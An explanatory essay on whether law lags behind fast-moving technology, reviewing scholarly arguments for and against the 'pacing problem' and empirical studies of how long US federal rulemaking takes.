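# Is the pacing problem real? Historical evidence on regulating fast-moving technologies

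## What does the claim that law lags behind technology say?

On 18 November 2025 James Boasberg, a US federal judge, ruled against the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a competition regulator, in its case against Meta, the owner of Facebook. The FTC had sued in December 2020 over Meta's purchases of Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014. According to a summary by the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, the judge found that the agency had not proved that Meta holds a monopoly now, when it competes with TikTok and YouTube, whatever power it held in the years of those purchases. He wrote in *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* that social media had "changed markedly" in the five years since the suit began.

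Lawyers and policy writers use "the pacing problem" for the claim that technological change outruns the ability of law and regulation to respond, so that rules arrive late or out of date. "Law lag" is an older name for the same idea. Some writers use the term more narrowly. The American Academy of Actuaries' *The Pacing Problem Unplugged* treats it as normal for rules to follow an invention and reserves the term for a lag that is "inordinate and unreasonable". Hardly anyone disputes that there is a delay; rules about drones, for example, came after drones. People disagree about how long the delay is, whether it is getting longer, and whether it does any harm.

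The complaint that law lags behind technology is much older than the computer. By 1858 American lawyers had two treatises on the particular legal problems of railways. In 1970 an Australian judge described the law as "marching with medicine but in the rear and limping a little". The legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses collected this line and many like it in *Recurring Dilemmas* (2007). The British MP Dawn Butler (2026) titled a column *It's Time the Law Caught Up With AI*.

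Two statements of the claim recur in later writing. The shorter is from Larry Downes, an American writer on business and technology, who wrote in *The Laws of Disruption* (2009) that "technology changes exponentially, but social, economic, and legal systems change incrementally". Taken literally, this implies a gap that widens forever, because a quantity that keeps doubling outgrows one that increases by equal steps. But Downes gives no unit for legal change, so nobody can test the claim as it stands. He did not mean it as a lament. The Technology Liberation Front (2018), a blog hostile to most technology regulation, suggests that for innovators the pacing problem looks more like a "pacing benefit".

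Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, wrote the fuller version for *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011), which he edited with Allenby and Herkert. His chapter argues that technology is speeding up while legal institutions are, if anything, slowing down. GenBank, a public database of DNA sequences, grew from 606 entries in 1982 to more than 108 million in 2009. Meanwhile, legislatures deadlock, agencies must complete more and more analysis before they can issue a rule, and courts take years to reach a final judgment. As a result, he says, some technologies fall under outdated rules and others escape meaningful oversight altogether.

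Marchant's best example of an outdated rule is the Delaney Clause, a 1958 amendment to US food law that banned any additive found to cause cancer in animals. Scientists soon came to think that at least half of all chemicals would cause cancer in animals at very high doses, yet Congress did not fix the clause until 1996. He points to assisted reproduction and genetic testing as areas where rules are missing. The chapter's evidence is stronger on technology, where it has growth figures, than on law, where it relies mostly on anecdotes and quotations from experts who share the worry. Marchant concedes that slow law brings stability, and he thought rules for nanotechnology would have been premature in 2011.

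Writers often mention the pacing problem together with the Collingridge dilemma, named after David Collingridge, who described it in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. Early in a technology's life, he argued, "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen", and by the time the need is plain, change is slow and costly. The Technology Liberation Front calls the dilemma more or less a restatement of the pacing problem, but the dilemma concerns knowledge rather than speed, which matters for remedies. A parliament that could pass a statute overnight would escape the pacing problem but still not know what to write. Collingridge did not think the position hopeless. He favoured governance that adapts to new evidence, as *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights, Is It Innovation at All?* (2025) points out.

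### How law gets made

"The law" in these complaints covers at least four things, and each moves at its own speed.

- A statute needs a majority in the legislature, and in the United States both houses must pass the same text and the president must normally sign it. Legislators can take up only a small share of possible subjects in any session. They often act after a disaster, and may then leave the subject alone for decades.
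- An agency regulation needs a statute that gives the agency its authority. In US rulemaking the agency publishes a proposal, takes public comments and issues a final version, which opponents can challenge in court. Whether added procedure has made this slower (the "ossification" thesis) is a matter for evidence.
- Guidance is an agency's statement of how it reads the law that it already enforces. It usually needs no round of comments, so an agency can issue it quickly. It does not bind firms as a regulation does, and the next administration can withdraw it just as quickly.
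- A court decision needs a dispute. Judges cannot pick their subjects, and they apply law that mostly predates the technology to events that have already happened. A first ruling can come soon after a product does. Appeals may then take years.

A country can therefore respond both quickly and slowly to the same technology if its courts rule on it in the first year and its legislature passes a statute in the thirtieth.

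### What new technology does to existing rules

Bennett Moses asked what exactly goes wrong in the law when technology changes, a question that the metaphor of a race leaves out. Her answer has four parts.

- People may need special laws to ban, restrict or encourage something new. In vitro fertilisation (IVF) brought calls for restriction, and some governments went the other way and required health insurers to pay for it.
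- Existing law may be uncertain. When a divorcing couple in Tennessee fought over their frozen embryos, the trial judge treated the embryos as children and gave them to the wife. An appeal court ordered joint control. The state's Supreme Court then held that embryos were neither persons nor property, and balanced the two parties' interests instead.
- A rule may cover too much or too little. The Americans with Disabilities Act protects workers whose impairment limits them now. As the US Supreme Court read it, the act did not clearly protect a healthy worker whose genetic test shows a risk of future disease, though an employer might discriminate for much the same reason.
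- A rule may become obsolete. Under a California provision of 1872, a child born to a wife who lived with her husband was conclusively his unless he was impotent. Courts had blood tests as evidence from the 1930s, and the state let such tests rebut the presumption only in 1980.

Marchant's missing rules correspond to the first item, and his outdated rules to the last two. Uncertainty does not clearly fit either category, and it is the problem that courts can resolve without new legislation. João Pedro Favaretto Salvador (2026), in *A First Approach to Legal Obsolescence in an Age of Technological Change*, distinguishes lag, which is a process, from obsolescence, which is the condition of a particular rule, and from a gap, which is a matter the law does not address. Salvador reviewed 62 works that call some law obsolete and found only seven authors or teams who had tried to define the word.

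Bennett Moses also argues that technologies cause legal problems only when they make new kinds of conduct possible, as railways and IVF did. An electric can opener saves time but requires no legal change. This weakens the inference from Marchant's growth figures, since a doubling of transistors or gene sequences need not double the number of legal problems. It may produce none for years and then several at once.

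### Three claims in one

Writers on the pacing problem tend not to distinguish between the claims that law inherently lags behind technology, that the gap is growing, and that the gap does harm. Any one of these could be true and the others false.

Maritza Dominguez Braswell (2025), a US judge, writes in *Law at the speed of innovation* that the American legal system is deliberative by design, so some lag is natural. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) builds lateness into the definition, as a "structural inability" of legal institutions to keep up. A technology that was covered by working law on the day it reached the market would count against this claim. That law could be tailored, meaning a statute or regulation written for the technology, or it could be existing law on fraud, negligence or securities. If existing law does not count, the claim is close to true by definition,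 because legislators rarely write a statute for a technology that does not yet exist. Critics press this point, and a commentary from the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) warns that the "too early or too late" refrain hides what law is doing in the meantime.

Showing that the gap is growing takes a series of measurements. Shaoshan Liu (2026), in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, describes a widening gap between the deployment of robots and the response of public institutions. In the foreword to Marchant's volume, the philosopher Peter French expected the lag, if left to increase, to grow exponentially. Intervals that held steady or shrank from older technologies to newer ones would count against both claims. Rosenblatt and Singer (2026), in *How Long Does It Take For Copyright Law To Catch Up With Technology?*, timed American copyright law's response to six ways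 of distributing music, from phonograph records to services that host users' uploads. The interval generally fell, from 71 years for records to a minimum of eight for the upload services.

That is evidence against a growing gap, but it is weaker than it looks because it comes from one body of law and one industry. Rosenblatt and Singer also measure each lag up to the last significant legal development, so a technology from the 2000s cannot yet show a lag of 71 years, and a later statute or ruling could still lengthen its interval. A defender of Downes could also reply that eight years now spans more generations of a product than it did in 1910.

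Harm is the hardest of the three to test, because it requires a comparison with events that did not happen. Liu argues that lag affects other dangers because it determines whether institutions notice job losses or safety failures before these become entrenched. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes a different harm, in which a rule written for one form of digital deception is useless by the time it takes effect and may also block unrelated innovations. Cases in which delay did little harm, or gave lawmakers the knowledge to write a better rule, would count against the claim. The facts of the Meta ruling can support either side, since they can be read as showing that the agency came too late to undo two harmful mergers or that competition from TikTok made its intervention unnecessary.

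### Four dates and two tests

Four dates allow a comparison between technologies: the first working demonstration, the first wide commercial use, the first legal response of any kind, and the first binding law tailored to the technology. The time between the last two shows how long a country relied on existing law and informal measures.

The choice of starting date can create or remove a lag. Rosenblatt and Singer's history of the phonograph dates Thomas Edison's first machine to 1877 but counts from 1901, when recordings became a mass medium. That year a court dismissed a music publisher's claim that cylinder recordings were illegal copies of its songs. In 1909 Congress gave composers rights over mechanical reproductions of their music, with a royalty set by statute. Recordings themselves got federal copyright only in 1972.

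| Years from | to the first ruling on recordings (1901) | to the first tailored law (1909) | to copyright in recordings (1972) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edison's first machine (1877) | 24 | 32 | 95 |
| The mass market (1901) | 0 | 8 | 71 |

Depending on the dates chosen, the law was 95 years late, eight years late, or on time. The zero is somewhat suspect, because the publisher lost, and a quick legal response is not always an adequate one. Still, all six figures are correct, and reporting only one of them partly decides the argument. Writers can also choose between dates for generative AI. Rosenblatt and Singer note that it reached public consciousness with the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, while artificial neural networks, the technique underneath it, date from the late 1950s.

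Wide commercial use is usually the fairer starting point for measuring the lag, because a law is hardly late if almost nobody can buy the product yet. For a technology that could do damage in its first trial, the demonstration is the better starting point.

Marchant's volume also proposes remedies, including scheduled reviews of rules, broad principles in place of detailed commands, and sunset clauses, which end a law on a set date unless lawmakers renew it. Speed alone is a poor measure of these remedies, and another test is whether the rules stay relevant as the technology changes. Congress passed the Audio Home Recording Act in 1992 to compensate copyright owners for digital copying, which then meant digital tape. Copying later moved to the internet, and Bennett Moses observes that the act did not compensate owners for most of it.

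The other is whether they protected established firms or designs from newer rivals, an effect known as lock-in. Bennett Moses illustrates the risk with an imaginary rule that every car must have anti-lock brakes, which would shut out any other brake that stops a car equally well. A rule that set a maximum stopping distance would let every such brake compete. But it would still keep out a car with mediocre brakes and a radar that warned the driver of hazards much earlier, even if that car killed fewer people.

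## What do critics of the claim dispute?

In 1999 the *Indiana Law Review* held a symposium on whether technology had outstripped the law. The law professor David Orentlicher rejected the premise in his reply, *The Misperception That Bioethics and the Law Lag Behind Advances in Biotechnology*. Later critics have had other reasons. Two of them do not think that faster law alone is the answer, but they want opposite things. Sheila Jasanoff, a Harvard professor who studies how law, science and society affect one another, wants the public to deliberate more before it takes up a technology. Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, wants officials to let people experiment unless there is a strong case for stopping them.

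In *Does Technology Really Outpace Policy, and Does It Matter?*, William Aspray and Philip Doty (2023) set out 12 arguments for the claim, then four brief criticisms and three longer ones. The 12 arguments point to weaknesses in how governments make policy, with the United States as the main example. Those weaknesses matter less if existing law already works or if delay does some good.

### Technology does not arrive outside the law

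Jasanoff argues that law helps make technologies, so it cannot simply trail behind them. In *Law, Science, and Technology*, a summary of her research, she points to intellectual property and tort liability, the law on compensation for injuries. Patent law affects which inventions are profitable, and liability law affects which risks a firm will take, before any product reaches the market. Scholars in her field call this mutual shaping "co-production". On this view, the idea that facts come first and norms follow is "largely an artifact of social thought", in the words of the abstract for the University of Oxford's *Clarendon Law Lectures 2025-26*.

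Gene editing illustrates her argument. In *CRISPR Democracy*, a 2015 essay in *Issues in Science and Technology*, Jasanoff, Benjamin Hurlbut and Krishanu Saha describe how much law already surrounded CRISPR, a technique for cutting DNA at chosen places, at a time when many people thought it had caught the law unprepared. Under US law, scientists were expected to commercialise discoveries made with public money. The University of California and the Broad Institute, a research centre in Massachusetts, were heading for a patent fight that observers thought could be worth more than a billion dollars in royalties. The National Institutes of Health, which funds much American medical research, already had the legal power, called "march-in rights", to override patents on inventions it had paid for. It had never used this power, even where high prices kept patients from a treatment.

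Critics of this kind often add that talk of law lagging behind technology excuses inaction. Jasanoff came close to saying this in *Technological Innovation Doesn't Have to Make Us Less Human*, a *Mother Jones* interview about her book *The Ethics of Invention* (2016). She said that when people treat a technology as deciding its own future, they become less careful about harmful designs and less sensitive to who loses. A presentation posted by the National Academies, the US scientific advisory bodies, applies the point to editing human embryos. It quotes the prediction that such editing "is going to happen, and to think otherwise is naïve", and calls this a self-fulfilling prophecy.

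Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, tries to break his undergraduates of the same habit. He told Justin Hendrix (2025), in *Ryan Calo Wants to Change the Relationship Between Law and Technology*, that the first reading he assigns is about how the Amish decide whether to accept a device. The Amish reject devices that do not fit their values of community and service, and sometimes keep an older, less efficient version.

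Jasanoff is difficult to use against the pacing problem because she believes in a lag herself. Richard Joyner (2016), who reviewed *The Ethics of Invention* for *Times Higher Education*, reports her view that legal protection usually arrives after a new technology does. According to another review, excerpted in the Federation of American Scientists' *Book Review* (2016), she argues that ethical deliberation has fallen behind innovation. Her most detailed example is the 1984 gas leak at Union Carbide's pesticide plant in Bhopal, India. Joyner writes that the legal systems of India and the United States both failed the victims and their families, who received nothing like adequate compensation.

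Bhopal also shows the limit of the objection that some law always exists. Property, company and injury law all applied to the plant, and people still went unprotected. The objection answers anyone who pictures a lawless technology, but not Marchant, whose concern is outdated rules. The critics' point about causes still stands. If lawmakers' earlier choices helped produce a gap, it is wrong to call the gap the natural result of fast technology, and speeding up the legislature may not close it.

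### Whether law can keep up

Bennett Moses objects to treating "law" and "technology" as things that each have a speed, and she offers her four kinds of legal problem as a replacement for the picture of a race. Joshua Fairfield, a law professor at Washington and Lee University, accepts that picture in *Runaway Technology* (2021) but thinks law can win the race. He argues that law is itself a social technology that people use to cooperate when their circumstances change, and that they can revise it because it consists of language. He urges lawyers to ask how fast the rules are changing instead of what they are today.

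He makes two further claims that are easier to check. First, lawyers and judges often wait years for a technology to mature because they think early law would be a mistake, so what looks like slowness may be patience. Second, the belief that law cannot keep up is a particularly American problem, since many other countries do regulate these technologies. He calls that belief "propaganda" that companies spread to avoid responsibility for the damage they do.

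Some evidence supports the idea that people can delay regulation on purpose. Jasanoff, Hurlbut and Saha write that many American biomedical scientists regulated themselves to head off legislation, and that this worked. But Fairfield's charge of propaganda is weak, because a company's motive for repeating a claim has no bearing on whether it is true, and people with no product to sell, such as Marchant, make the claim too. Companies also sometimes seek regulation, as Google did around 2010 when it asked Nevada for a law on driverless cars.

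The larger difficulty is that Fairfield argues only that law can keep up, while Marchant says that it does fall behind, and both may be right. Fairfield even predicts an "ever-increasing disconnect" between society and its tools, similar to Marchant's growing gap, unless people start work now. He also thinks that law does not seriously constrain government surveillance. He therefore disputes only the claim that lag is inherent. His book suggests a good test of that claim. If the same technology reached several countries at about the same time and they took very different lengths of time to respond, the technology's speed cannot be the whole explanation.

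### Law that comes too early

Gregory Dickinson, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, thinks the danger is that lawmakers will regulate new technology too hastily, rather than too slowly. In *Law Proofing the Future* he describes a cycle in which the public marvels at an invention, then fears it, and then lawmakers restrict it. He gives two reasons to expect the restrictions to be bad. Legislators lack the detailed, scattered knowledge needed to write good rules for something new. And a few large firms have more to gain or lose from the rules than any one voter does, so the firms shape them. His recent example is a 2024 Mississippi law that requires social media platforms to verify users' ages. Of two small networks, Bluesky withdrew from the state and Mastodon said it lacked the means to comply.

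His main historical cases are the printing press and the elevator. The Catholic Church at first called printing a "divine art". After the Reformation spread through cheap pamphlets, the Church required approval before publication and drew up an Index of Prohibited Books. The English Crown licensed printers and appointed censors, and its court of Star Chamber limited the number of printers. Printers and authors who disobeyed risked prison, fines or mutilation.

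The fear of elevators was partly justified, because ropes frayed and people died. At an exhibition in New York in 1854, Elisha Otis stood on a hoist and had an assistant cut the rope, and his new safety brake stopped the fall within inches. The Haughwout department store in the same city installed the first passenger elevator in 1857, then removed it because customers would not ride in it. Courts later applied the ordinary law of negligence to elevator accidents, asking whether the owner had taken reasonable care. Legislatures added detailed rules on rope strength, brakes and operators. Many states barred anyone under 18 from operating an elevator that travelled faster than 200 feet a minute (a little over two miles an hour). A New York law of 1919 barred women from operating elevators before seven in the morning, and women complained that its real purpose was to give their jobs to men.

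Dickinson's own dates do not support his description of the legal response to the elevator as "swift". The earliest court ruling he cites is from 1880, 26 years after Otis's demonstration. By 1895, a Wisconsin court described elevators as "in such universal use" that it would not class them as imminently dangerous. The earliest elevator statute he dates is Minnesota's of 1901, 47 years after the demonstration, which required licensed operators in cities of more than 50,000 people. Other statutes may well be older, since a legal treatise of 1905 already describes several, but his account gives no evidence of one near the 1850s. Printing is no better an example of a swift response, since the first papal Index appeared in 1559, about a century after Gutenberg's Bible, though some local censors acted sooner.

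Several of his other examples stop before the last stage of the cycle. Critics around 1800 said that novels made women idle, and a Brooklyn newspaper warned in 1899 of a "brain-rot contagion" from magazines, but he reports no resulting law in either case. The comic book scare brought a quick response in 1954, when a psychiatrist's book blamed comics for juvenile delinquency, a Senate subcommittee held hearings, and publishers adopted a restrictive code in October. But publishers wrote that code themselves to forestall a law. His count of more than 150 federal bills on AI in a single Congress likewise measures proposed laws rather than enacted ones.

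So the examples look selected. They are good evidence that people panic about new media and that some of the resulting rules are silly or self-serving, though even there the evidence is sometimes thin. Dickinson supposes that Minnesota's licensing law pleased the elevator operators' union, but according to the newspaper report he cites, which is from the following year, the union was still planning to seek a ban on unlicensed operators. Finding out whether law more often rushes than lags would require listing technologies without knowing how the law had treated them, then counting the cases of each. Neither Dickinson nor Marchant attempts this.

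Among these critics, Calo gives the best example of hasty lawmaking, and fear had little to do with it. At Google's request, Nevada passed a law covering any car in which a computer did what a driver would ordinarily do. Google had shown lawmakers its own car, which did everything itself, and they wrote the rule around that one version of the technology. Makers of luxury cars then noticed that cars with lane correction, adaptive cruise control and self-parking also seemed to need a special licence plate and a $10 million bond. Nevada repealed the law within a year and started again.

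Dickinson's argument that existing law can handle new technology is stronger than his account of the history. Existing law, he says, mostly concerns conduct and harm, so it carries over to new tools. Defamation liability depends on whether someone published a false and damaging statement and was at fault, not on whether a person composed the words, so it can cover a chatbot's falsehoods much as it covered a telephone directory that misprinted a repair shop's slogan. After Toyota cars accelerated without warning, a federal court in 2013 let the lawsuits proceed although the plaintiffs' expert could not identify the precise software fault. Dickinson grants that new technology "very often" requires legal innovation, by which he means that judges will have to work out how an old principle applies. He thinks new statutes should be rare.

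But Dickinson's own elevator history shows that judge-made law can lag too. In a Wisconsin case of 1895, the court dismissed a claim against an elevator manufacturer because the plaintiff had no contract with the company. That was the general law at the time, and courts did not widely adopt strict liability for defective products, which spares the victim from proving negligence, until the middle of the twentieth century. Judge-made law also works only after somebody has been hurt and can prove a case. Dickinson accepts that a self-driving car may cause a crash in which nobody can locate the fault. He lists several possible answers, from leaving the loss with the victim and the victim's insurer to holding the manufacturer liable regardless of fault, but does not choose among them. Somebody has to choose, and it is not obvious that it should be a court rather than a legislature.

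Dickinson does not deny that technology moves faster than legislation, but he argues that "however fast technology may move, the law must not chase it". He calls the legislative process slow-moving and also accuses legislators of acting prematurely. These criticisms are compatible because a legislature can pass a bad rule in a hurry and then take decades to repair it, as Congress did with the Delaney Clause.

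### The uses of delay

Downes and Thierer think the gap is often a good thing. Thierer's book *Permissionless Innovation* (2014) argues that people should by default be free to try new technologies and business models. He warns against policy that is "guided at every turn by fear of hypothetical worst-case scenarios". Maureen Ohlhausen, then a member of the FTC, similarly credited the internet's benefits to entrepreneurs' freedom to experiment. If nobody yet knows which uses will matter, early rules will suppress some of the good ones, and nobody will notice the loss.

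A post on the Technology Liberation Front blog states the argument more precisely, using work by the economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck on how firms invest under uncertainty. Investments are hard to undo, their payoffs are uncertain, and firms can usually postpone them, so the chance to wait and learn has a value of its own. Economists call this chance a real option. The post argues that most regulation has the same three features, so regulators choose between regulating now and deciding later.

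A made-up example shows how waiting to regulate can be better. Suppose a technology has an even chance of being harmful, and that if it is, it will do 50 units of damage a year for four years. A rule would prevent all of the damage but cost 80 units, which nobody could recover. Regulating at once would prevent 100 units of damage on average, for an expected net benefit of 20. If the government instead waits a year and learns the truth, it regulates only if the technology is harmful. The rule then prevents the remaining 150 units of damage, for a net benefit of 70. Because there is an even chance of this, waiting has an expected net benefit of 35.

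The answer depends on the numbers, though. If the first year's damage were 100 units out of the same total of 200, waiting would be worth only 10, and the government should act at once. It should also act at once if the industry grew so much during the year that the rule's cost rose from 80 to 150, because waiting would then be worth nothing. The second case illustrates the Collingridge dilemma. The calculation also assumes that a year of waiting reveals the truth, but asbestos caused lung cancer in workers roughly 20 years after they breathed it in, and a government that waits without collecting evidence may learn nothing.

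The blog post assumes that lawmakers rarely undo regulations, but Nevada's quick repeal shows that they sometimes do. Delay also helps experimenters only where the law allows whatever it doesn't mention. A company can't sell a new medicine until a regulator approves it, so a slow regulator holds back drug innovation. People who favour a hands-off approach should therefore welcome lag in some industries and object to it in others.

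The same post denies that technology can outpace society. It quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who says "society's ability to adapt" is the main limit on how fast people adopt new things. The shoppers who refused to ride in the Haughwout elevator fit his view. But buyers can adapt quickly to a product that harms people who never chose it, and those people most need the law.

### What evidence can settle

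Aspray and Doty ask in their title whether technology outpaces policy and whether it matters. Evidence can settle most of the first question, but the second is partly about values. In the example of the harmful technology, the 50 units of damage fall on the people injured, while the 80 units of cost fall on firms and their customers. Subtracting one from the other treats the two groups' losses as interchangeable. Thierer and Jasanoff could agree on every date in a technology's history and still disagree about whether the people who bore the risk should have had a say first.

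Dickinson's objection is the one the historical cases can test best. If he is right, courts should have coped tolerably well with existing law before tailored law arrived, tailored law should have appeared soon after a technology reached wide commercial use, and lawmakers should soon have had to amend or repeal it. Fairfield's claim that law can keep up is testable where several countries faced the same technology at once. Judging the value of delay means comparing places that acted early with places that waited, and asking who was hurt in the meantime.

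Dates cannot refute Jasanoff's general thesis, since some law will be present in every case. A history can show whether earlier law shaped the technology, and whether officials already held powers they did not use.

The evidence is limited for both Dickinson and his critics because the early internet, biotechnology, drones, cryptocurrency and AI are technologies that already come up in debates about lag. Five such cases could disprove the claim that law always falls behind, but they cannot show how often it does.

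## Is lawmaking slow, and has it become slower?

Marchant's claim that the gap between technology and law is growing depends on legal institutions slowing down, or at least not speeding up, but his chapter offered mostly anecdotes as evidence. Other scholars have measured how long rulemaking takes, and nearly all of them studied US federal agencies, because the government publishes proposed and final regulations, with their dates, in a daily journal called the *Federal Register*.

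### The ossification thesis

The basic rulemaking procedure that Congress set in 1946 required agencies to give only a concise statement of their reasons with each final rule. In *Some Thoughts on "Deossifying" the Rulemaking Process*, Thomas McGarity (1992) argued that later additions had made this procedure stiff and burdensome. He took the word "ossification", the hardening of tissue into bone, from Donald Elliott, a former general counsel of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA).

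McGarity, a law professor, blamed all three branches of government for slowing rulemaking. From about 1970, the federal appeals court in Washington took what one of its judges called a "hard look" at new rules. It sent back rules that lacked detailed reasons or some discussion of the alternatives, so agencies began assembling an enormous record to defend each rule. Presidents from Nixon onward had the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) review agencies' drafts. In 1981 Ronald Reagan made agencies send OMB all their proposed rules, with a cost-benefit analysis for each major one. A single analysis could cost more than two million dollars. Congress also required studies of a rule's effects on the environment, small businesses and paperwork.

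McGarity expected that agencies would, as a result, begin fewer rules, take longer over each, abandon more of them halfway, and put more of their policies into guidance and other informal statements.

The favorite example of writers on slow rulemaking is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rule on peanut butter. The FDA began deciding in 1959 what share of peanut butter must be peanuts, and the matter ended in court in 1970, after hearings that filled nearly 8,000 pages. The case is poor evidence for McGarity's argument because the FDA was using an older, trial-like procedure that agencies now rarely use, and because the case began before most of the requirements he blames. A law professor who studied it attributed much of the delay to officials who thought the question unimportant.

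### Before and after 1976

*Testing the Ossification Thesis* (2012), by Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee of the University of Wisconsin, examines every rule that the Interior Department proposed for public comment between 1950 and 1990. The department covers endangered species, grazing, mining and national parks. Yackee and Yackee chose it because they wanted to follow one department from the 1950s onward, and the EPA dates only from 1970. They matched 2,792 proposals to 2,718 final rules and compared the period up to 1975 with the period after it, when ossification had supposedly set in.

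| Interior Department | Up to 1975 | 1976–1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals a year (from 1955) | 72 | 111 |
| Share of proposals that became final rules | 89% | 88% |
| Final within 200 days of the proposal | about 80% | about 40% |
| Final within one year | about 90% | about 65% |
| Average length of a National Park Service final rule | 849 words | 4,014 words |

The Interior Department proposed more rules than before and abandoned hardly any more of them, contrary to two of McGarity's predictions. The Yackees' evidence on guidance is more limited, as it comes from interviews with eleven Interior officials. None of them saw informal statements as a substitute for proper rules, mainly because judges deferred to an agency's reading of the law if it had gone through public comment. The Supreme Court ended this kind of deference in 2024, which weakened that incentive.

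The prediction about delay held up. The share of rules that the department finished within 200 days fell by half. The Yackees acknowledge this but deny that it amounts to ossification, because about nine in ten rules were still final within two years and only 17 took five years or more. They add that the extra time may have had some benefit. In 1959 the Park Service could deal with public comments in one sentence, without saying whether it had received any. A 1986 rule on signs and structures in a Washington park included nearly 6,000 words summarizing the comments and replying to them.

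Some of the slowdown also reflects a change in the work. The Endangered Species Act of 1973 gave Interior's wildlife service a stream of contested scientific decisions. The service finished a little under 60% of those rules within a year, compared with nearly all of its other rules. But the act cannot explain the whole slowdown, because the Park Service and the land management bureau also slowed down and did not administer it.

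When the Yackees discussed their findings with McGarity, he said he was claiming that rulemaking had become worse than it should be, not worse than it used to be. They wondered whether anyone could test that claim. The comparison with the past still matters for the pacing problem, which holds that the gap between technology and law is growing.

### Every agency since the 1980s

The Yackees' earlier study, from 2010, covered 14,495 rules that agencies across the whole federal government began between 1988 and 2006. It drew on the Unified Agenda, which the government has published twice a year since 1983 and in which agencies report the rules they are working on. In *In Search of Slowness*, published in The Regulatory Review, Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, called the study the most sophisticated test of the thesis to date.

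After controlling for other influences, such as a department's budget and any deadline, the Yackees found that most rules reviewed by OMB finished sooner than other rules. If added procedure causes delay, they should have taken longer. Review was associated with extra delay only for the minority of rules that had already taken about 21 months. The Yackees suspect that agencies pay more attention to rules that the White House is watching. If so, the result is weak evidence on whether review itself saves time, but it is still hard to reconcile with the idea that review delays most rules.

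In a later chapter based on the same source, they found that the median time from proposal to final rule was 12 months and the mean was 18. About one rule in ten took more than three years. According to The Regulatory Review's *Is the Rulemaking Process Really a Quagmire?* (2013), the yearly median was ten months in 1987 and stayed between nine and 13 months for the next two decades. The median varied much more between agencies than between years. It was three months at NOAA, the ocean and weather agency, and 24 months at the FDA.

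These figures cannot show whether rulemaking slowed in the 1970s, because they begin later. Together with the Interior data, they suggest that it slowed once, around the time McGarity said it did, and then levelled off. This gives Marchant some support, but it is not the steady slowing that would widen the gap every year.

The measured delays from single steps are also short. The Yackees found that OMB's review of a proposed rule took an average of 44 days under Reagan and 48 under George H. W. Bush. The Regulatory Review reported that agencies missed their target dates by a median of 49.5 days when they extended the comment period, compared with seven days for other rules. Losing in court usually doesn't end a rule. Another scholar traced 61 cases in which the D.C. Circuit sent a rule back between 1985 and 1995, and the agency saved at least part of the rule in all but five.

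### The rules that matter most

Richard Pierce (2012) replied to the Yackees in the same law review issue with *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*. He admitted that he was not neutral, having accepted the thesis long ago, and that he and its other supporters had often stated it too broadly. He argued that ossification affects only controversial, high-stakes rules, about a hundred a year, and that averaging them with thousands of routine rules hides the effect. He also conceded that studies of the important rules had mostly looked at one or a few at a time, and he called for better research.

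The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that would like more checks on regulators, timed 361 rules issued between 2005 and 2014, each with an effect on the economy of at least $100 million. The median was 401 days. Cato counted from a rule's first appearance in the Unified Agenda, which may come before the formal proposal, though writers sometimes give the figure as the time from proposal to final rule. Forty of the rules, or 11%, took more than five years, and six of those took more than ten.

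Delay was concentrated in certain agencies. The EPA's air office typically needed two and a half years for a major rule. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates dangers at work, issued four major rules in the whole period, and they took a decade on average. The agency that runs Medicare, the health insurance programme for older people, needed just over a year, but it has to update many of its payment rates every year, which probably pulls the overall median down. Pierce is right that some important rules take very long, but on these figures they are a minority even among important rules.

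*Ossification's Demise?* (Johnson, 2008) examined the EPA, the agency that features in most of the complaints about slow rulemaking. The EPA generally finished the rules it issued between 2001 and 2005 within one and a half to two years, and the rules that had to go through the most procedure did not take much longer than the rest. Opponents challenged 75% of its most important rules in court, so its lawyers had good reason to be careful.

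Pierce's best objection is that nearly all these measurements start too late. Judges reject a final rule that the proposal did not foreshadow, so an agency must do most of the work before it publishes anything. He cites a study by Wendy Wagner and two colleagues of 90 EPA rules on toxic air pollution, which took an average of four years before the proposal and one and a half after it. Pierce applies that ratio to Interior's rules and concludes that most of them took six to eight years in total. This inference is doubtful, because a change to a park's sign regulations needs far less groundwork than an emission standard. For technically difficult rules, though, five or six years is probably a better estimate than one.

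He also rejects 1976 as the dividing line. Courts were already burdening agencies in the 1960s, he says, and Supreme Court rulings in 1973 and 1978 lightened the load. If those rulings were the main influence, Interior's rules should have become faster after 1976, but they became slower. Pierce calls the difference between the two periods "relatively small", which understates the best evidence for his position.

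Pierce proposes judging whether rulemaking takes too long by the deadlines Congress sets and by the opinion of people who know the agencies. A 1985 study found that the EPA had met only 17% of 328 deadlines in the Clean Air Act, and the aviation regulator later missed deadlines for drones. That is a serious failure by Congress's own standard, but some of the deadlines may have been impossible, and a missed deadline does not reveal the cause. Pierce also knows of no specialist in any agency's work who doubts that ossification is a problem. But specialists tend to remember the rules that got stuck, and the Yackees set out to check their shared belief.

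More recent figures suggest that rulemaking has slowed. Public Citizen's *Regulatory Delays Reach New Heights* (2016) reported that rules in 2015 and 2016 had record delays and that OSHA's averaged more than 12 years. However, Public Citizen campaigns for stronger regulation, and its result may not mean that rulemaking slowed, because an administration that clears its old backlog before leaving office raises the average age of the rules it finishes.

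### Rules that agencies never began

All the figures so far omit rules that agencies never proposed, and most also omit rules that agencies never finished. If officials expect ten years of hearings and lawsuits and decide not to start, no delay appears in the data, and the average time may even fall because the hardest rules are missing. Johnson warns that this could explain his own reassuring numbers, and the Yackees admit that they could not test for it.

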